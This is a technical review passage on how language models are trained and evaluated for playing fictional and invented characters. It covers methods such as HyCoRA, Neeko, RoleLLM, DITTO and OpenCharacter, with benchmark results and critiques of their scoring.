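$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_p)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_j)/\tau}}$$

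where $P(i)$ is the set of responses in the batch by the same character, sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the term distinguishes near from far. Suppose a batch contains four responses, one of them by Freddy Krueger, the killer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films. If Krueger's vector is equally similar to all four, his example contributes $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The contribution shrinks as his vector moves towards his own response and away from the others. Yang and colleagues switch the term on only after some ordinary training, because at first the model's internal states say little about who is speaking.

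HyCoRA was tested on RoleBench, a set of questions and reference answers for 95 English-speaking and five Chinese-speaking characters. The main measure was ROUGE-L, which scores how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the response in the same order. On general questions in English, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 26.88 without role-play training, 37.11 with a shared adapter and 37.65 with HyCoRA. On questions about the character's own story, the scores were 18.81, 31.14 and 31.31. Nearly all of the improvement came from training on RoleBench, and HyCoRA's design added little. The difference was larger with some base models when GPT-4 judged the responses. With ChatGLM2, HyCoRA had an average win rate of 0.56 and the shared adapter 0.36.

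The comparison with Neeko covers only the five Chinese characters. On general questions, one character scored 49.46 with an independent adapter, 52.35 with Neeko and 54.33 with HyCoRA. On questions about the character's story, another scored highest with an independent adapter (31.97), followed by Neeko (31.12) and HyCoRA (30.88).

Yang and colleagues also tested the system with parts changed or removed. When the hypernetwork generated both matrices, so that the characters shared neither, ROUGE-L on general questions fell from 50.69 to 48.89. Removing the contrastive term, which pushes the characters apart, lowered it only to 50.42. Sharing one matrix therefore helped more on these questions than the contrastive term did.

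### Do characters interfere with one another?

Later experiments suggest that the interference Shao and colleagues feared does exist, but is not always the bigger problem.

Kong, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *SHARP*, measured whether a model keeps a character's relationships straight. They had models play a protagonist such as Harry Potter while other characters made simple statements, some true and some false. A faithful Harry should tend to side with Ron even when Ron is wrong, and against Malfoy even when Malfoy is right. Their score is

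$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r\,(F_r - T_r)$$

where $n$ is the number of other characters, $F_r$ is the share of character $r$'s false statements that the protagonist fails to reject, $T_r$ is the share of true statements that the protagonist fails to accept, and $s_r$ is $+1$ for friends and $-1$ for enemies. A protagonist with as many friends as enemies who treats them all alike scores zero.

Neeko scored 2.11% and Character-LLM 6.48%. Kong and colleagues suspect that putting all the characters into one model confused their relationships. But the two systems have different base models, and both also did badly because they failed to accept most of the true statements. Neeko failed to accept 77% of them and Character-LLM 67%, whereas Llama 2 failed to accept only 7% before any role-play training. Both systems were trained on scenes in which characters respond to unfamiliar topics with confusion.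 A noncommittal answer counts as a failure here, so this training may explain part of the result.

Kong and colleagues then ran a fairer comparison, training Qwen1.5 models on the same data, with either one model per character or one model for all the characters. With full fine-tuning, the separate models preserved the characters' relationships slightly better. With LoRA adapters, the shared model did better, perhaps because the extra data helps a small adapter more than interference between characters hurts it.

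Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Personas*, trained a model on 15 RoleBench characters with three adapters and a standard gate that mixed them. They expected the adapters to specialise, but the gate used much the same mixture for every character, and any single adapter did about as well as all three. They then made the gate take each character's identity into account and added penalties for similar mixtures and similar adapters. On 13 of the characters, ROUGE-L rose from 22.43 to 24.83, compared with 14.97 for the model before role-play training. Separation therefore helped, but less than a third as much as the original training had. Because the 15 characters still shared three adapters, the result is compatible with HyCoRA's finding that some sharing is useful.

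### Playing someone outside the roster

HyCoRA cannot play a new character without further training. It identifies characters by number, and Yang and colleagues leave the personality descriptions out of its prompt. Eleanor Whitfield has no number, so the hypernetwork has no vector to generate her $A_c$ from. A developer could train a new vector on examples of her speech and leave everything else frozen, which would take little compute. However, Yang and colleagues test only characters from the training set.

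Neeko can take on a new character. Yu and colleagues tested this by training it on eight of Character-LLM's nine characters and asking it to play the ninth, first by fusion and then by expansion. They compared it with Llama 2 7B Chat, prompted with a description of the character, and with a shared adapter that they trained further on the new character.

| System | Trained on the new character? | Speaking style | Knowledge of the character | Average of seven scores |
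|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, prompted | No | 6.02 | 4.94 | 5.53 |
| Shared adapter | Yes | 4.46 | 5.55 | 5.48 |
| Neeko, fusion | No | 4.27 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
| Neeko, expansion | Yes | 4.83 | 5.61 | 5.62 |

Taken at face value, these results contradict the claim that a model trained on a fixed set of characters generalises poorly. A mixture of adapters for eight other characters scored 5.57 on a character it had not been trained on, almost the same as Neeko's 5.61 on characters it was trained on. Training a new block raised the average score by only 0.05.

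The knowledge scores call for caution because fusion scored as well as expansion on facts about the character, although a mixture of other characters' blocks contains no such facts. All nine of Character-LLM's characters are famous, so the facts probably came from Llama 2's pretraining. Fusion did worst on speaking style, where pretraining is less help. The prompted model's high style score is also suspect, because the model tended to add stage directions, such as Caesar adjusting his toga, and the judge may have rewarded them.

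The test also lacks an important control. Yu and colleagues did not ask the underlying Llama 2 model to play the ninth character with every block switched off, or with only Caesar's block switched on. Without those scores, it is unclear whether mixing the blocks helped, hurt or made no difference. Three human raters preferred Neeko to the other systems on knowledge, but they rated only the version with a newly trained block. A single famous character is also too small a sample to settle the question.

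Neeko's results on other benchmarks are less favourable. *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied Neeko's method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on CharacterBench, which has 3,956 characters. The resulting model averaged 3.44, against 3.59 for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.73 for the original model with no role-play training. On SocialBench, which has a different set of characters, Neeko's method scored 0.722 and the original model 0.727. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, Neeko's method lowered the SocialBench score more, from 0.633 to 0.587.

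These figures show that Neeko's method can make a capable assistant worse at playing a wide range of characters. But they do not isolate the effect of new characters, because Tang and colleagues took 650 training examples at random from CharacterBench without setting any characters aside, so the test may include characters from the training data. If their version of Neeko used the same 650 examples, it also had far too little data to train a block for each character. The original had well over a thousand scenes for each one.

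The problem also occurs outside fixed rosters. In *RoleMRC*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Character-LLM's single questions to three role-playing models trained on other data. The models scored between 5.38 and 6.31 out of 7, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general assistant, scored 6.52. In longer interviews, the best of the three scored 6.04, almost matching Llama's 6.05.

### Where the claim comes from

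*AdaMARP* cites Character-LLM, Neeko and HyCoRA as examples of strong fidelity with limited generalisation to new roles. It gives no measurements to support this, and its own comparisons are mainly with models trained on large collections of characters. It adds that such systems are unsuitable when a model must play arbitrary characters without retraining for each one. That is true of HyCoRA by design, but Neeko's fusion does let it play new characters without retraining, however well or badly it plays them.

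Peng and Chen make the same claim, citing *RoleLLM* (2023) for the statement that fine-tuned models are limited to their training data. But *RoleLLM* trained one model on many characters, and on ten held-out characters it reports better imitation of speaking style, with no noticeable gain in character-specific knowledge. This mixed result concerns multi-character training and doesn't show how a model trained on Beethoven alone would perform.

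The claim is therefore partly a fact about design, since Character-LLM and HyCoRA cannot add a character without more training. It also includes a largely untested prediction that their training makes a model worse at following new profiles.

The prediction matters less in practice for Neeko and HyCoRA than for Character-LLM, because the adapter leaves the original model unchanged. A developer who needs Eleanor Whitfield can switch the adapter off, put her profile in the prompt and have the original model play her as well as it could before the adapter was trained.

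## What carries over to an unseen character: RoleLLM and DITTO

Neeko held out one character, but two other early projects held out more. In 2023 the *RoleLLM* team trained one model on 80 characters and tested it on ten others. In 2024 Lu and colleagues used a method called DITTO to train models on 3,902 characters, and tested them on 100 others. In both projects, training made the models sound much more like characters they had not trained on. Neither method added facts about those characters, so any facts the models used came from the prompt or from pre-training.

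### A hundred characters from scripts

*RoleLLM* uses 100 characters chosen from 916 English and 24 Chinese scripts. GPT-4 rated the candidates by how distinctive their speech was, so the cast includes Jack Sparrow, Hannibal Lecter, Shrek and HAL 9000. GPT-4 also wrote a short description and some catchphrases for each character, which the researchers checked.

They used this material to build RoleBench, which has 168,093 question-and-answer pairs. Most of them (147,609) use general questions from existing training sets for assistants. GPT-4 answered these questions in character, using a prompt that contained the character's description, catchphrases and five relevant exchanges from the script. For example, when asked for the length of a list of three fruits, GPT-4 playing Hannibal Lecter replied "Three, my dear" and complimented the selection.

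The other 20,484 pairs are about the character's own story. GPT-3.5 generated each question and answer from a passage of the script or from the description, and rated how complete or factual the question was. The team dropped the 30% of candidates with low ratings, then removed about two thirds of the rest as near-duplicates.

They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on these pairs for five epochs, using a single rank-8 adapter for all the English characters, and called the result RoleLLaMA. Each prompt contains the character's name, description and catchphrases, along with an instruction to speak like that character. To have the model play someone new, a user only has to replace this text.

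LLaMA trained directly on the script dialogue scored lower on all three of the team's measures than LLaMA with no further training. The team attributed this to noise in the scripts.

### How the three scores work

All three measures use ROUGE-L, the score for shared wording from HyCoRA's tests. In its usual form, it is

$$F = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

where $m$ is the length of the response, $n$ the length of the reference answer, and $\ell$ the length of the longest sequence of words that they share in the same order, even with other words in between. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no word in common score 0. The figures below are multiplied by 100.

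The scores for style, accuracy and role knowledge differ only in the reference answer. The style score uses GPT-4's in-character answer to a general question, and the accuracy score uses the answer to the same question with no character involved. The role knowledge score uses GPT-3.5's answer to a question about the character's story.

One question about a character's story was what Jack Sparrow's most prized possession is. RoleLLaMA, answering as Sparrow, named his ship, the Black Pearl, which the team considers the right answer. GPT-4, prompted to be Sparrow, chose his compass, but spoke of Sparrow as someone else, saying the compass had once belonged to "the infamous Captain Jack Sparrow."

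### Ten held-out characters

The team trained the model on 80 of the English-speaking characters and tested it on ten others that were not in the training set. Playing each of the ten, the model answered 500 general questions as well as questions about that character's own story.

| Model | Style | Accuracy | Role knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no further training | 13.2 | 12.3 | 25.5 |
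| Alpaca 7B | 23.2 | 35.3 | 25.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 20.8 | 25.5 | 27.8 |
| RoleLLaMA | 41.3 | 41.1 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 60.2 | 53.2 | 29.9 |

RoleLLaMA's style score is 18 points higher than that of Alpaca, which is LLaMA with ordinary instruction training. It is also three times LLaMA's own score, but that comparison is less fair because LLaMA was never trained to answer questions.

Role knowledge did not improve on the held-out characters, where RoleLLaMA scored 25.7 and LLaMA scored 25.5. In a separate test on characters from its training data, RoleLLaMA scored 38.1. The team finds the lack of improvement unsurprising, because a model that has learned nothing about a character can only be confused by questions about that character's past.

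The pattern makes sense if style is largely a skill and role knowledge is a set of stored facts. Turning a description and a catchphrase into a manner of speaking is much the same task for every character, so training on Shrek can help a model speak like Jack Sparrow, but it won't teach the model facts about Sparrow, such as the name of his ship.

Another of the team's experiments, on trained characters, supports the same conclusion. A model trained only on the general questions scored 35.7 for style and 21.4 for role knowledge, while one trained only on the story questions scored 25.1 and 28.2. The two halves of RoleBench evidently taught different things, although role knowledge was highest (38.1) when the model was trained on both.

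RoleLLaMA's style score was only 32.9 on trained characters, lower than on unseen ones, but the test on trained characters used new questions. The test on unseen characters apparently did not, so the model had probably seen other characters answer many of the same questions. This could also explain why its accuracy was higher on unseen characters. The scores therefore do not show that RoleLLaMA plays unseen characters better than those it was trained on.

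The 38.1 also needs careful interpretation, because RoleLLM tested trained characters with questions it had removed from the training data as near-duplicates. RoleLLaMA was answering questions that resembled its training examples, so the score shows that it retained what it had learned but gives little evidence of whether it could answer other questions about the same characters.

In an appendix, *RoleLLM* gives different role-knowledge scores for new characters, 35.0 for a model trained on the story questions and 28.1 for one that was not. According to a footnote, this comparison used only the test portion of the new characters' questions, to prevent data leakage. Leakage would be a danger only if the model had trained on the other questions about those characters, in which case the characters would no longer be unseen. The paper doesn't make clear whether the model did this, so 25.7 is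 the safer figure.

### What shared wording misses

ROUGE-L can give a right answer and a wrong one the same score. Suppose the reference answer is "Three, my dear" and two models reply "There are three items, my dear" and "Four, my dear". The first reply shares three words with the reference, so it scores $2 \times 3/(6+3)$, or 0.67. The second shares only two words but is shorter, so it also scores 0.67, from $2 \times 2/(3+3)$.

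The style score has a similar weakness. GPT-4 wrote the references for every character, and RoleBench answers average about 30 words. A model that learns to reply at that length, in the breezy tone GPT-4 uses for role-play, will share more words with the references whichever character it plays. RoleLLaMA also beat Alpaca on accuracy, although a character's voice should make an answer less like the plain reference. That suggests some of its gains came from length and phrasing. Scoring its Jack Sparrow answers against GPT-4's Shrek answers would help show how much of the style was specific to Sparrow. Removing the characters' names, as Peng and Chen later did, would show how much of it came from the description.

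The role-knowledge score barely measures knowledge. GPT-4 surely contains far more information about film characters than LLaMA 7B, but it scored only about four points higher on held-out characters. On the trained characters, GPT-4 scored 32.3, below RoleLLaMA. An answer can get much of its score by repeating words from the question, and RoleLLaMA was trained on the phrasing of GPT-3.5, which wrote the reference answers.

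However, phrasing cannot explain the difference between trained and held-out characters. RoleLLaMA could apply the phrasing it learned from GPT-3.5 to any character, but its score rose only for those whose stories were in its training data. The finding that facts did not carry over therefore holds even though the measure is weak. A different measure also gives the style result some support. When GPT-3.5 compared answers for the held-out characters, it chose RoleLLaMA's over prompted GPT-4's 49.5% of the time, compared with 37.7% for Vicuna's and 17.0% for Alpaca's.

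None of these measures covers a character's values. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes RoleBench as a test of surface fidelity. *RoleCDE*'s nearly 24,000 dilemmas set a character's interests against ordinary ethics. In one, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. GPT-5.1 took the character's side in only 25% of the dilemmas. When Lai and colleagues trained small models to take the character's side more often, the models' overlap scores on RoleBench barely moved, even though their decisions changed.

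### DITTO: questions in pairs, and a profile that disappears

DITTO starts from Shanahan and colleagues' idea that a language model already contains a great many characters. If so, the model should not need examples from GPT-4 of how those characters talk. Lu and colleagues at Alibaba therefore used each model to write its own training conversations.

DITTO's character profiles come from Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata. To choose the characters, its researchers ranked real and fictional people by how many pages Wikipedia and its sister projects had about them, so the list favours the famous. The dataset has 3,902 characters and 7,086 conversations in English and Chinese, with about five exchanges per conversation.

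The model uses the profiles of two characters to write questions that one could answer and the other could not, because of their era, age, occupation or fictional world. Each question tests the first character's knowledge and whether the second will admit ignorance. Alice, for example, should be able to describe the Cheshire Cat but should know nothing about the American cartoon *Family Guy*. Questions that a character could not answer were a small addition to the training data in Character-LLM, but they are part of DITTO's basic design.

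Next, the model answers the questions with the character's full profile in its prompt. Lu and colleagues compare this to reading comprehension, since the model can find the facts in the profile. The prompt also includes an instruction to refuse any question that does not fit the character, and to explain the refusal in character.

Before training, they delete the profile. All that remains is a line such as "You are Edward III of England, king of England". In the notation used for the training objectives above, the model with its original weights $\theta_0$ writes each answer from the full profile $C_i$:

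$$y_i \sim P(y \mid x_i, C_i; \theta_0)$$

The training then teaches it to give the same answer from the short line $c_i$:

$$\theta_D = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, c_i; \theta)$$

Any fact in $C_i$ that is missing from $c_i$ now has to come from the weights. For example, if the answer mentions a battle Edward III fought that is no longer in the prompt, training rewards the model for recalling the battle.

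Lu and colleagues applied this to four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-Chat, from 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Each training run took 300 steps of 128 conversations, about five passes over the data. They used 32 A100 chips for the three smaller models and 64 for the largest.

### A hundred held-out figures

For the test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote conversations for 100 further characters, with 498 questions in all. The models again saw only the short line about each character. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, and each decision was the majority of three attempts.

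For identity, the judge picked the speaker from four candidates. For knowledge, it scored the answers from 1 to 10 against the relevant facts. For refusal, it decided whether the character had declined each question, and the researchers compared these decisions with human labels of what the character could know.

| Model | Identity, before and after | Knowledge, before and after | Refusal, before and after |
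|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.60, 0.78 | 3.13, 3.81 | 0.65, 0.73 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.52, 0.82 | 3.87, 4.97 | 0.70, 0.76 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.52, 0.90 | 4.15, 6.03 | 0.68, 0.80 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.54, 0.90 | 4.92, 6.64 | 0.67, 0.82 |

The characters were much easier to recognise when the trained models played them, even though none of the 100 had been in the training data. The two largest models beat GPT-4's identity score of 0.80. GPT-4 still scored higher for knowledge of the characters, at 7.62 against 6.64 for the best DITTO model. The identity score is a loose measure of style, because the judge may recognise a speaker from a fact or a name as easily as from a turn of phrase.

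Unlike RoleLLaMA, these models also scored higher for knowledge of new characters. They probably already knew the facts about the 100 held-out figures and learned to bring them up, since training on 3,902 other people cannot have taught them those facts. The gain was smallest for the 1.8B model (0.68 points) and much larger for the 14B and 72B models (1.88 and 1.72), which would make sense if the larger models had more to recall. RoleLLaMA may have had little stored knowledge, or ROUGE-L may not have detected an improvement that a judge would have noticed.

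Two details make the improvement look less impressive. Lu and colleagues had first removed the role-play examples from Qwen-Chat's ordinary training, so the "before" scores belong to deliberately weakened assistants. For the smallest model, a prompt also achieved almost as much as the training. Before DITTO training, the 1.8B model scored 0.76 for identity, 3.77 for knowledge and 0.73 for refusal when given the prompt the researchers used for writing conversations, without the profile. After DITTO training, it scored 0.78, 3.81 and 0.73. The training may mostly have taught it to behave as if it had been told to stay in character. Lu and colleagues give no such figures for the larger models.

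### Weak teachers and strong students

In DITTO the same model writes the conversations and learns from them. To see which role matters more, Lu and colleagues separated the two. Each of four Qwen models wrote a full set of conversations as the teacher, and each then trained on every set as the student, giving 16 combinations.

Students learned identity easily, even from a weak teacher. In all 16 combinations, the student was easier to recognise than its teacher.

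Knowledge depended much more on the student. Replacing the 1.8B teacher with the 72B one improved the 1.8B student only marginally. With the same teacher, larger students consistently scored higher. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn the manner of role-play from poor examples, but that its own knowledge limits what it can say about a character.

DITTO also reports that students scored lower than their teachers on knowledge and refusal. This comparison is unfair to the students because the teachers had the full profile in the prompt during the test, while the students had only the short line. Comparisons between students avoid this problem, since none of them could see a profile.

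The results for the largest model suggest that the teacher matters more than Lu and colleagues allow when they say that a strong base model is essential and the training data is not the main bottleneck. After learning from the 1.8B teacher, the 72B student scored only about as well on knowledge as the self-taught 7B model, which scored 4.97. The 72B model had scored 4.92 before any role-play training, and 6.64 after learning from its own conversations. If these figures are comparable, learning from the weak teacher gave it almost none of that improvement. A large student seems to need good examples to bring out the facts it already knows, even though small students cannot use the facts in a good teacher's examples.

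### Knowing when to refuse

DITTO raised the largest model's refusal score from 0.67 to 0.82, which suggests that the ability to admit ignorance also carries over to new characters. Later work shows that this ability is less reliable than the score implies.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, tested this with two questions. They first asked models playing 40 characters, real and fictional, whether they had heard of something outside the character's time or world. Then they asked a factual question about the same thing, with four possible answers and the option of declining. GPT-5.5 correctly denied knowing the thing 86.9% of the time but declined the factual question only 45.2% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, with 94.0% and 64.4%.

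The models were rarely guessing. Han and colleagues looked at cases where GPT-5.5 had denied knowing a person from outside the character's world and then answered correctly. When it played that person instead, it gave the right answer to a related question in 98% of those cases. These figures are not comparable with DITTO's, which come from free conversation, because a model given a list of answers may be more likely to choose one.

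The wording and layout of the prompt can matter too. In one of Zhang's experiments, characters played by Gemma 4 31B did not use speech they could not hear. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information, they used it at a rate 62 percentage points above guessing, up from 0. Lu and colleagues tested every character with the same kind of short introduction, so their refusal scores may not hold for prompts that look different.

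### Later tests on other characters

Other researchers have since used DITTO's 100 characters as a benchmark. In *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs*, Yang and colleagues tested Character-LLM on them and reported scores of 0.91 on both identity and refusal for their own model, SimsChat, so DITTO's recognisability results are no longer unusual.

Newer studies suggest that supervised fine-tuning on many characters helps with new ones, but often not by much. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) tested video-capable models on characters from films that were absent from the training data. Fine-tuning raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 69.4 to 70.6. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring answers more likely, brought it to 72.7. A much larger general model, InternVL3-38B, scored 76.4 without role-play training.

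Fine-tuning can also lower the score on a different set of characters. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 3.64 on CharacterBench before role-play training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 3.57, while reinforcement learning on the same data raised it to 3.73. The differences are small but in the same direction as in the video study. Supervised fine-tuning may do worse because it rewards a model for reproducing particular answers, which may include habits that suit only the training characters, while reinforcement learning rewards any answer that the judge scores highly.

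### Why hiding the profile favours the famous

Removing the profile is a sensible way to train a model to play Edward III, because he appears in the pre-training text. A user can type his name and a few words, and the model fills in his wars and his family from what it learned there.

Eleanor Whitfield is an invented character, so the model's weights contain no facts about her. Suppose DITTO's training data had included her, with the one-sentence persona as the short line. The model might have used her full profile to write an answer that mentions her childhood in Portland. Once the profile was removed, nothing in the prompt or the weights would have favoured Portland over Boston. The model could have memorised the answer, but that would not help it play any other character. Over thousands of invented people, it might also have learned to make up a birthplace and state it confidently whenever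 someone asked for one.

RoleLLaMA's training has a milder form of the same problem. Its prompts keep the description, but many of the story questions ask about script events that the description leaves out.

Lu and colleagues tested the trained DITTO models only with short introductions to well-known figures. Their results show that recall and manner carry over to other famous people, but not whether a model still follows a new profile as closely as it did before training. This matters for invented characters, because a user would normally supply a full profile. A DITTO model might use that profile well, since it wrote its training data from profiles. But training might also have made it worse at this, because DITTO deliberately trains for recall, and Goyal and colleagues found that instruction tuning can make a model rely less on its prompt and more on its weights.

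Even for famous characters, knowledge scores are higher when the profile stays in the prompt. The untrained 1.8B model scored 4.40 with the profile, while the same model scored 3.81 after DITTO training without it. Identity scores were almost the same, at 0.77 and 0.78.

Some later systems keep information about the character in the prompt during both training and use. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model, with 1.9 billion weights, trained on about 80,000 dialogues from more than a thousand characters. For each exchange, the software searches the character's past lines and adds relevant ones to the prompt. A user can create a character by uploading a small collection of lines, so the character's manner need not be in the weights. But the lines have to be good. When the *RoleLLM* team added script excerpts to RoleLLaMA's prompts, its role-knowledge score on trained characters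 fell from 38.1 to 36.7, which they blamed on irrelevant and noisy excerpts.

Searching past lines only works once someone has written them, which is still a burden for a user like Whitfield's creator. OpenCharacter avoids this by training on invented characters with their full profiles in the prompt. Because the model has no knowledge of these characters to recall, it has to use the profiles.

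## Twenty thousand invented characters: OpenCharacter

In *CharacterGLM*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) paid people to act out conversations with invented characters for a family of Chinese role-playing models with 6, 12 and 66 billion weights. *OpenCharacter* (Wang and colleagues, January 2025) used language models to write the conversations instead, which made it possible to train on about 20,000 characters.

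### Characters written by hand

Zhou and colleagues hired workers in pairs. One worker chose a character and filled in a profile, which covered facts such as occupation and family, and habits such as catchphrases and dialect. The other talked to the character, either as an ordinary user or as someone from the same fictional world. The characters included historical figures, game heroes, classmates, pets and stock romantic leads such as the overbearing boss.

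The other training data needed people too. GPT-4 wrote some of the conversations, but its Chinese was too formal and workers had to rephrase it. Workers also extracted dialogue from novels and scripts by hand, because software struggled to separate the speakers and describe the scene. Users then talked to an early version of the model and corrected its replies until they were satisfied, and the corrected conversations became training data. Inspectors checked all the data. Zhou and colleagues released part of it, 1,034 conversations with 250 characters.

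The largest model, CharacterGLM-66B, was competitive for its time. Ten people each created two characters, talked to every model for at least 20 turns and rated it from 1 to 5. CharacterGLM-66B scored 4.21 and GPT-4 scored 4.15, a difference that means little with only 20 characters. The 12B and 6B versions scored 3.33 and 3.08, below GPT-3.5 at 3.49. The comparison left out the same models without role-play training, so it does not measure how much training on the conversations helped. On the much larger *CharacterBench* (2024), CharacterGLM scored 3.54 out of 5 in Chinese, about the same as two other commercial role-playing models and below a third, Baichuan-NPC, at 3.65.

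The released conversations average about 32 messages, with about four conversations for each character. At that rate, 20,000 characters would need some 83,000 conversations and 2.6 million messages. A pair of workers exchanging one message a minute would need about 44,000 hours, not counting the profiles and the checking. People have covered thousands of characters by hand only when each character needed very little work. *CharacterBench*, for example, has 3,956 characters but fewer than six human-annotated samples for each.

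Zhou and colleagues had Claude 2 summarise, paraphrase and restyle their existing profiles to get more use from them, but a paraphrased profile still describes the same character.

### From a sentence to a person

Language models soon repeat themselves when simply asked to invent people. Samuel, Zou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write personas for their *PersonaGym* benchmark and stopped at 200, because beyond that the personas' attributes began to overlap.

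Wang and colleagues started instead from Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024), which some of the same researchers created. It contains a billion short personas that software derived from web data, so their variety comes from the web rather than from a single model. The public release has 200,000 of them. By August 2026, two newer public collections had about a million personas each, according to *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), so a shortage of personas no longer limits this kind of training.

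A language model then expanded each persona into a profile. It added Eleanor Whitfield's name, age and temperament, which her persona lacked. Lu and colleagues used the same method for RoleMRC, where GPT-4o expanded about 10,500 Persona Hub sentences into profiles, of which 10,200 passed checking. The RoleMRC profiles also include samples of the character's speech and the limits of what the character knows.

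The 20,000 profiles may not describe 20,000 distinct characters. *DeepPersona* (2025) criticises synthetic personas as often shallow and simplistic, and Whitfield's profile is an example. It describes her as inquisitive, with a deep respect for history, which could be true of many other researchers and gives little indication of how she would behave in an argument.

### Rewriting an answer or writing a new one

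Wang and colleagues then needed conversations. They took ordinary questions of the kind that developers use to train assistants, and had a language model answer them in character. They tried two ways of producing the answers. In rewriting, the model sees the profile $C$, the question $x$ and an existing plain answer $y_0$, which it puts into the character's voice:

$$y \sim P(y \mid x, y_0, C)$$

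In generation, it has only the profile and the question:

$$y \sim P(y \mid x, C)$$

Suppose Whitfield is asked whether brain cells can move. Rewriting takes the biology from an existing answer, so her profile mainly affects the phrasing. When the model generates a new answer instead, her profile can also affect which points come up and in what order.

Models trained on generated answers scored higher than those trained on rewritten ones. One likely reason is that rewritten answers keep most of the original's content, so a historian and a nurse give the same answer in different styles. A rewritten answer also depends on the plain answer $y_0$, which is not in the training prompt, so the model has to reproduce points from a text it cannot see. A generated answer depends only on the profile and the question, both of which the model sees in training.

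Rewriting has an advantage when the original answer is reliable, because the facts are already right, whereas generating a new answer passes on the writing model's mistakes. For the final version of OpenCharacter, the writing model was LLaMA-3 70B Instruct, a general assistant almost nine times the size of the model Wang and colleagues were training.

### Three characters for each question

OpenCharacter gives each question to three randomly chosen characters. If each question had only one answer, a model that saw the data more than once could memorise the answers and never use the profile. Because there are three different answers, ignoring the profile raises the model's loss by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 nats per answer, as in the toy example for Character-LLM.

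So the model needs the profile, but not all of it. Three random characters will seldom have the same job, and "historian" may be enough to tell Whitfield from a nurse and a plumber. Nothing in this design forces the model to use the fact that she was born in Portland. Names are less of a shortcut here than they were with the nine famous people, because the model hasn't already learned how an Eleanor Whitfield speaks.

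Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, used a very similar design and tested whether the model learned to use its prompt. Their prompts describe what a user values in an answer, such as having several solutions to a programming problem. They wrote three such descriptions for each of about 66,000 questions, had GPT-4 Turbo write answers to fit them, and trained Mistral 7B on those answers. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the trained model from 1 to 5 on descriptions not used in training.

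| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Generally helpful answers, no description | 3.88 |
| Tailored answers, description left out | 4.01 |
| Tailored answers, description included | 4.17 |

Including the description accounted for more than half of the total improvement of 0.29. The trained model's answers to the same question under three different descriptions also shared less wording than those of Mistral's own assistant, with an average overlap of 0.23 against 0.26. This is good evidence that training on several answers to one question can teach a model to follow a new description, although these descriptions were of user preferences rather than characters.

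### How PersonaGym scores a persona

Wang and colleagues tested their models on PersonaGym. For each of its 200 personas, GPT-4o picks suitable settings, such as a wedding or a hiking trail, from a list of 150 and writes ten questions for each of five tasks, which gives 10,000 questions in total. The personas are invented, so a model cannot answer from stored facts about them.

In one task, the model has to choose what the persona would do in a situation, and in another it has to explain something the persona has done. A third tests vocabulary and tone. The persona consistency task uses direct questions about the persona's attributes, and the toxicity control task uses provocative questions on sensitive subjects, with high scores for answers that stay civil. For every question, a language model also writes a sample answer at each score from 1 to 5 to guide the judges. Samuel and colleagues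 average the scores of two judges, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 70B.

Wang and colleagues obtained these averages:

| Model | PersonaGym score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B Instruct | 4.45 |
| LLaMA-3 8B Instruct after OpenCharacter training | 4.52 |
| Best version of GPT-4o, prompted | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-3 70B Instruct, prompted | 4.58 |

The trained 8B model scores almost as high as GPT-4o on PersonaGym, but this is less impressive given how close together the scores on that benchmark are. Eight of the ten models that Samuel and colleagues tested scored between 4.36 and 4.51. GPT-3.5 scored 4.38, and GPT-4.5, a far more capable model, scored only 4.51. Samuel and colleagues take this as a sign that capable models are not necessarily good at playing personas. It could equally mean that the benchmark is too coarse to separate good models from very good ones.

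The gain of 0.07 is small but probably real. Samuel and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.27 for LLaMA-3 8B. If this measures the variation between the 200 personas, the uncertainty in the average is about $0.27/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.02. The gain is more than three times that, while the difference of 0.01 between the trained model and GPT-4o could easily be chance. However, the judge and settings matter almost as much as the training, since LLaMA-3 8B scored 4.49 in Samuel and colleagues' evaluation and 4.45 in Wang and colleagues'.

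### Where the gain came from

Speaking style and toxicity control improved, while persona consistency fell slightly. Style had the most room to improve, because LLaMA-3 8B scored 3.97 for style in Samuel and colleagues' tests, compared with 4.77 for persona consistency and 4.74 for toxicity control.

Better toxicity control is weak evidence of better role-playing, because a model can do well at this task without playing the character. Claude 3 Haiku often refused to take on a persona, pointing out that it was an AI assistant. It came last overall with 3.64 but scored 4.94 for toxicity control, close to the top. Toxicity control makes up a fifth of the PersonaGym score.

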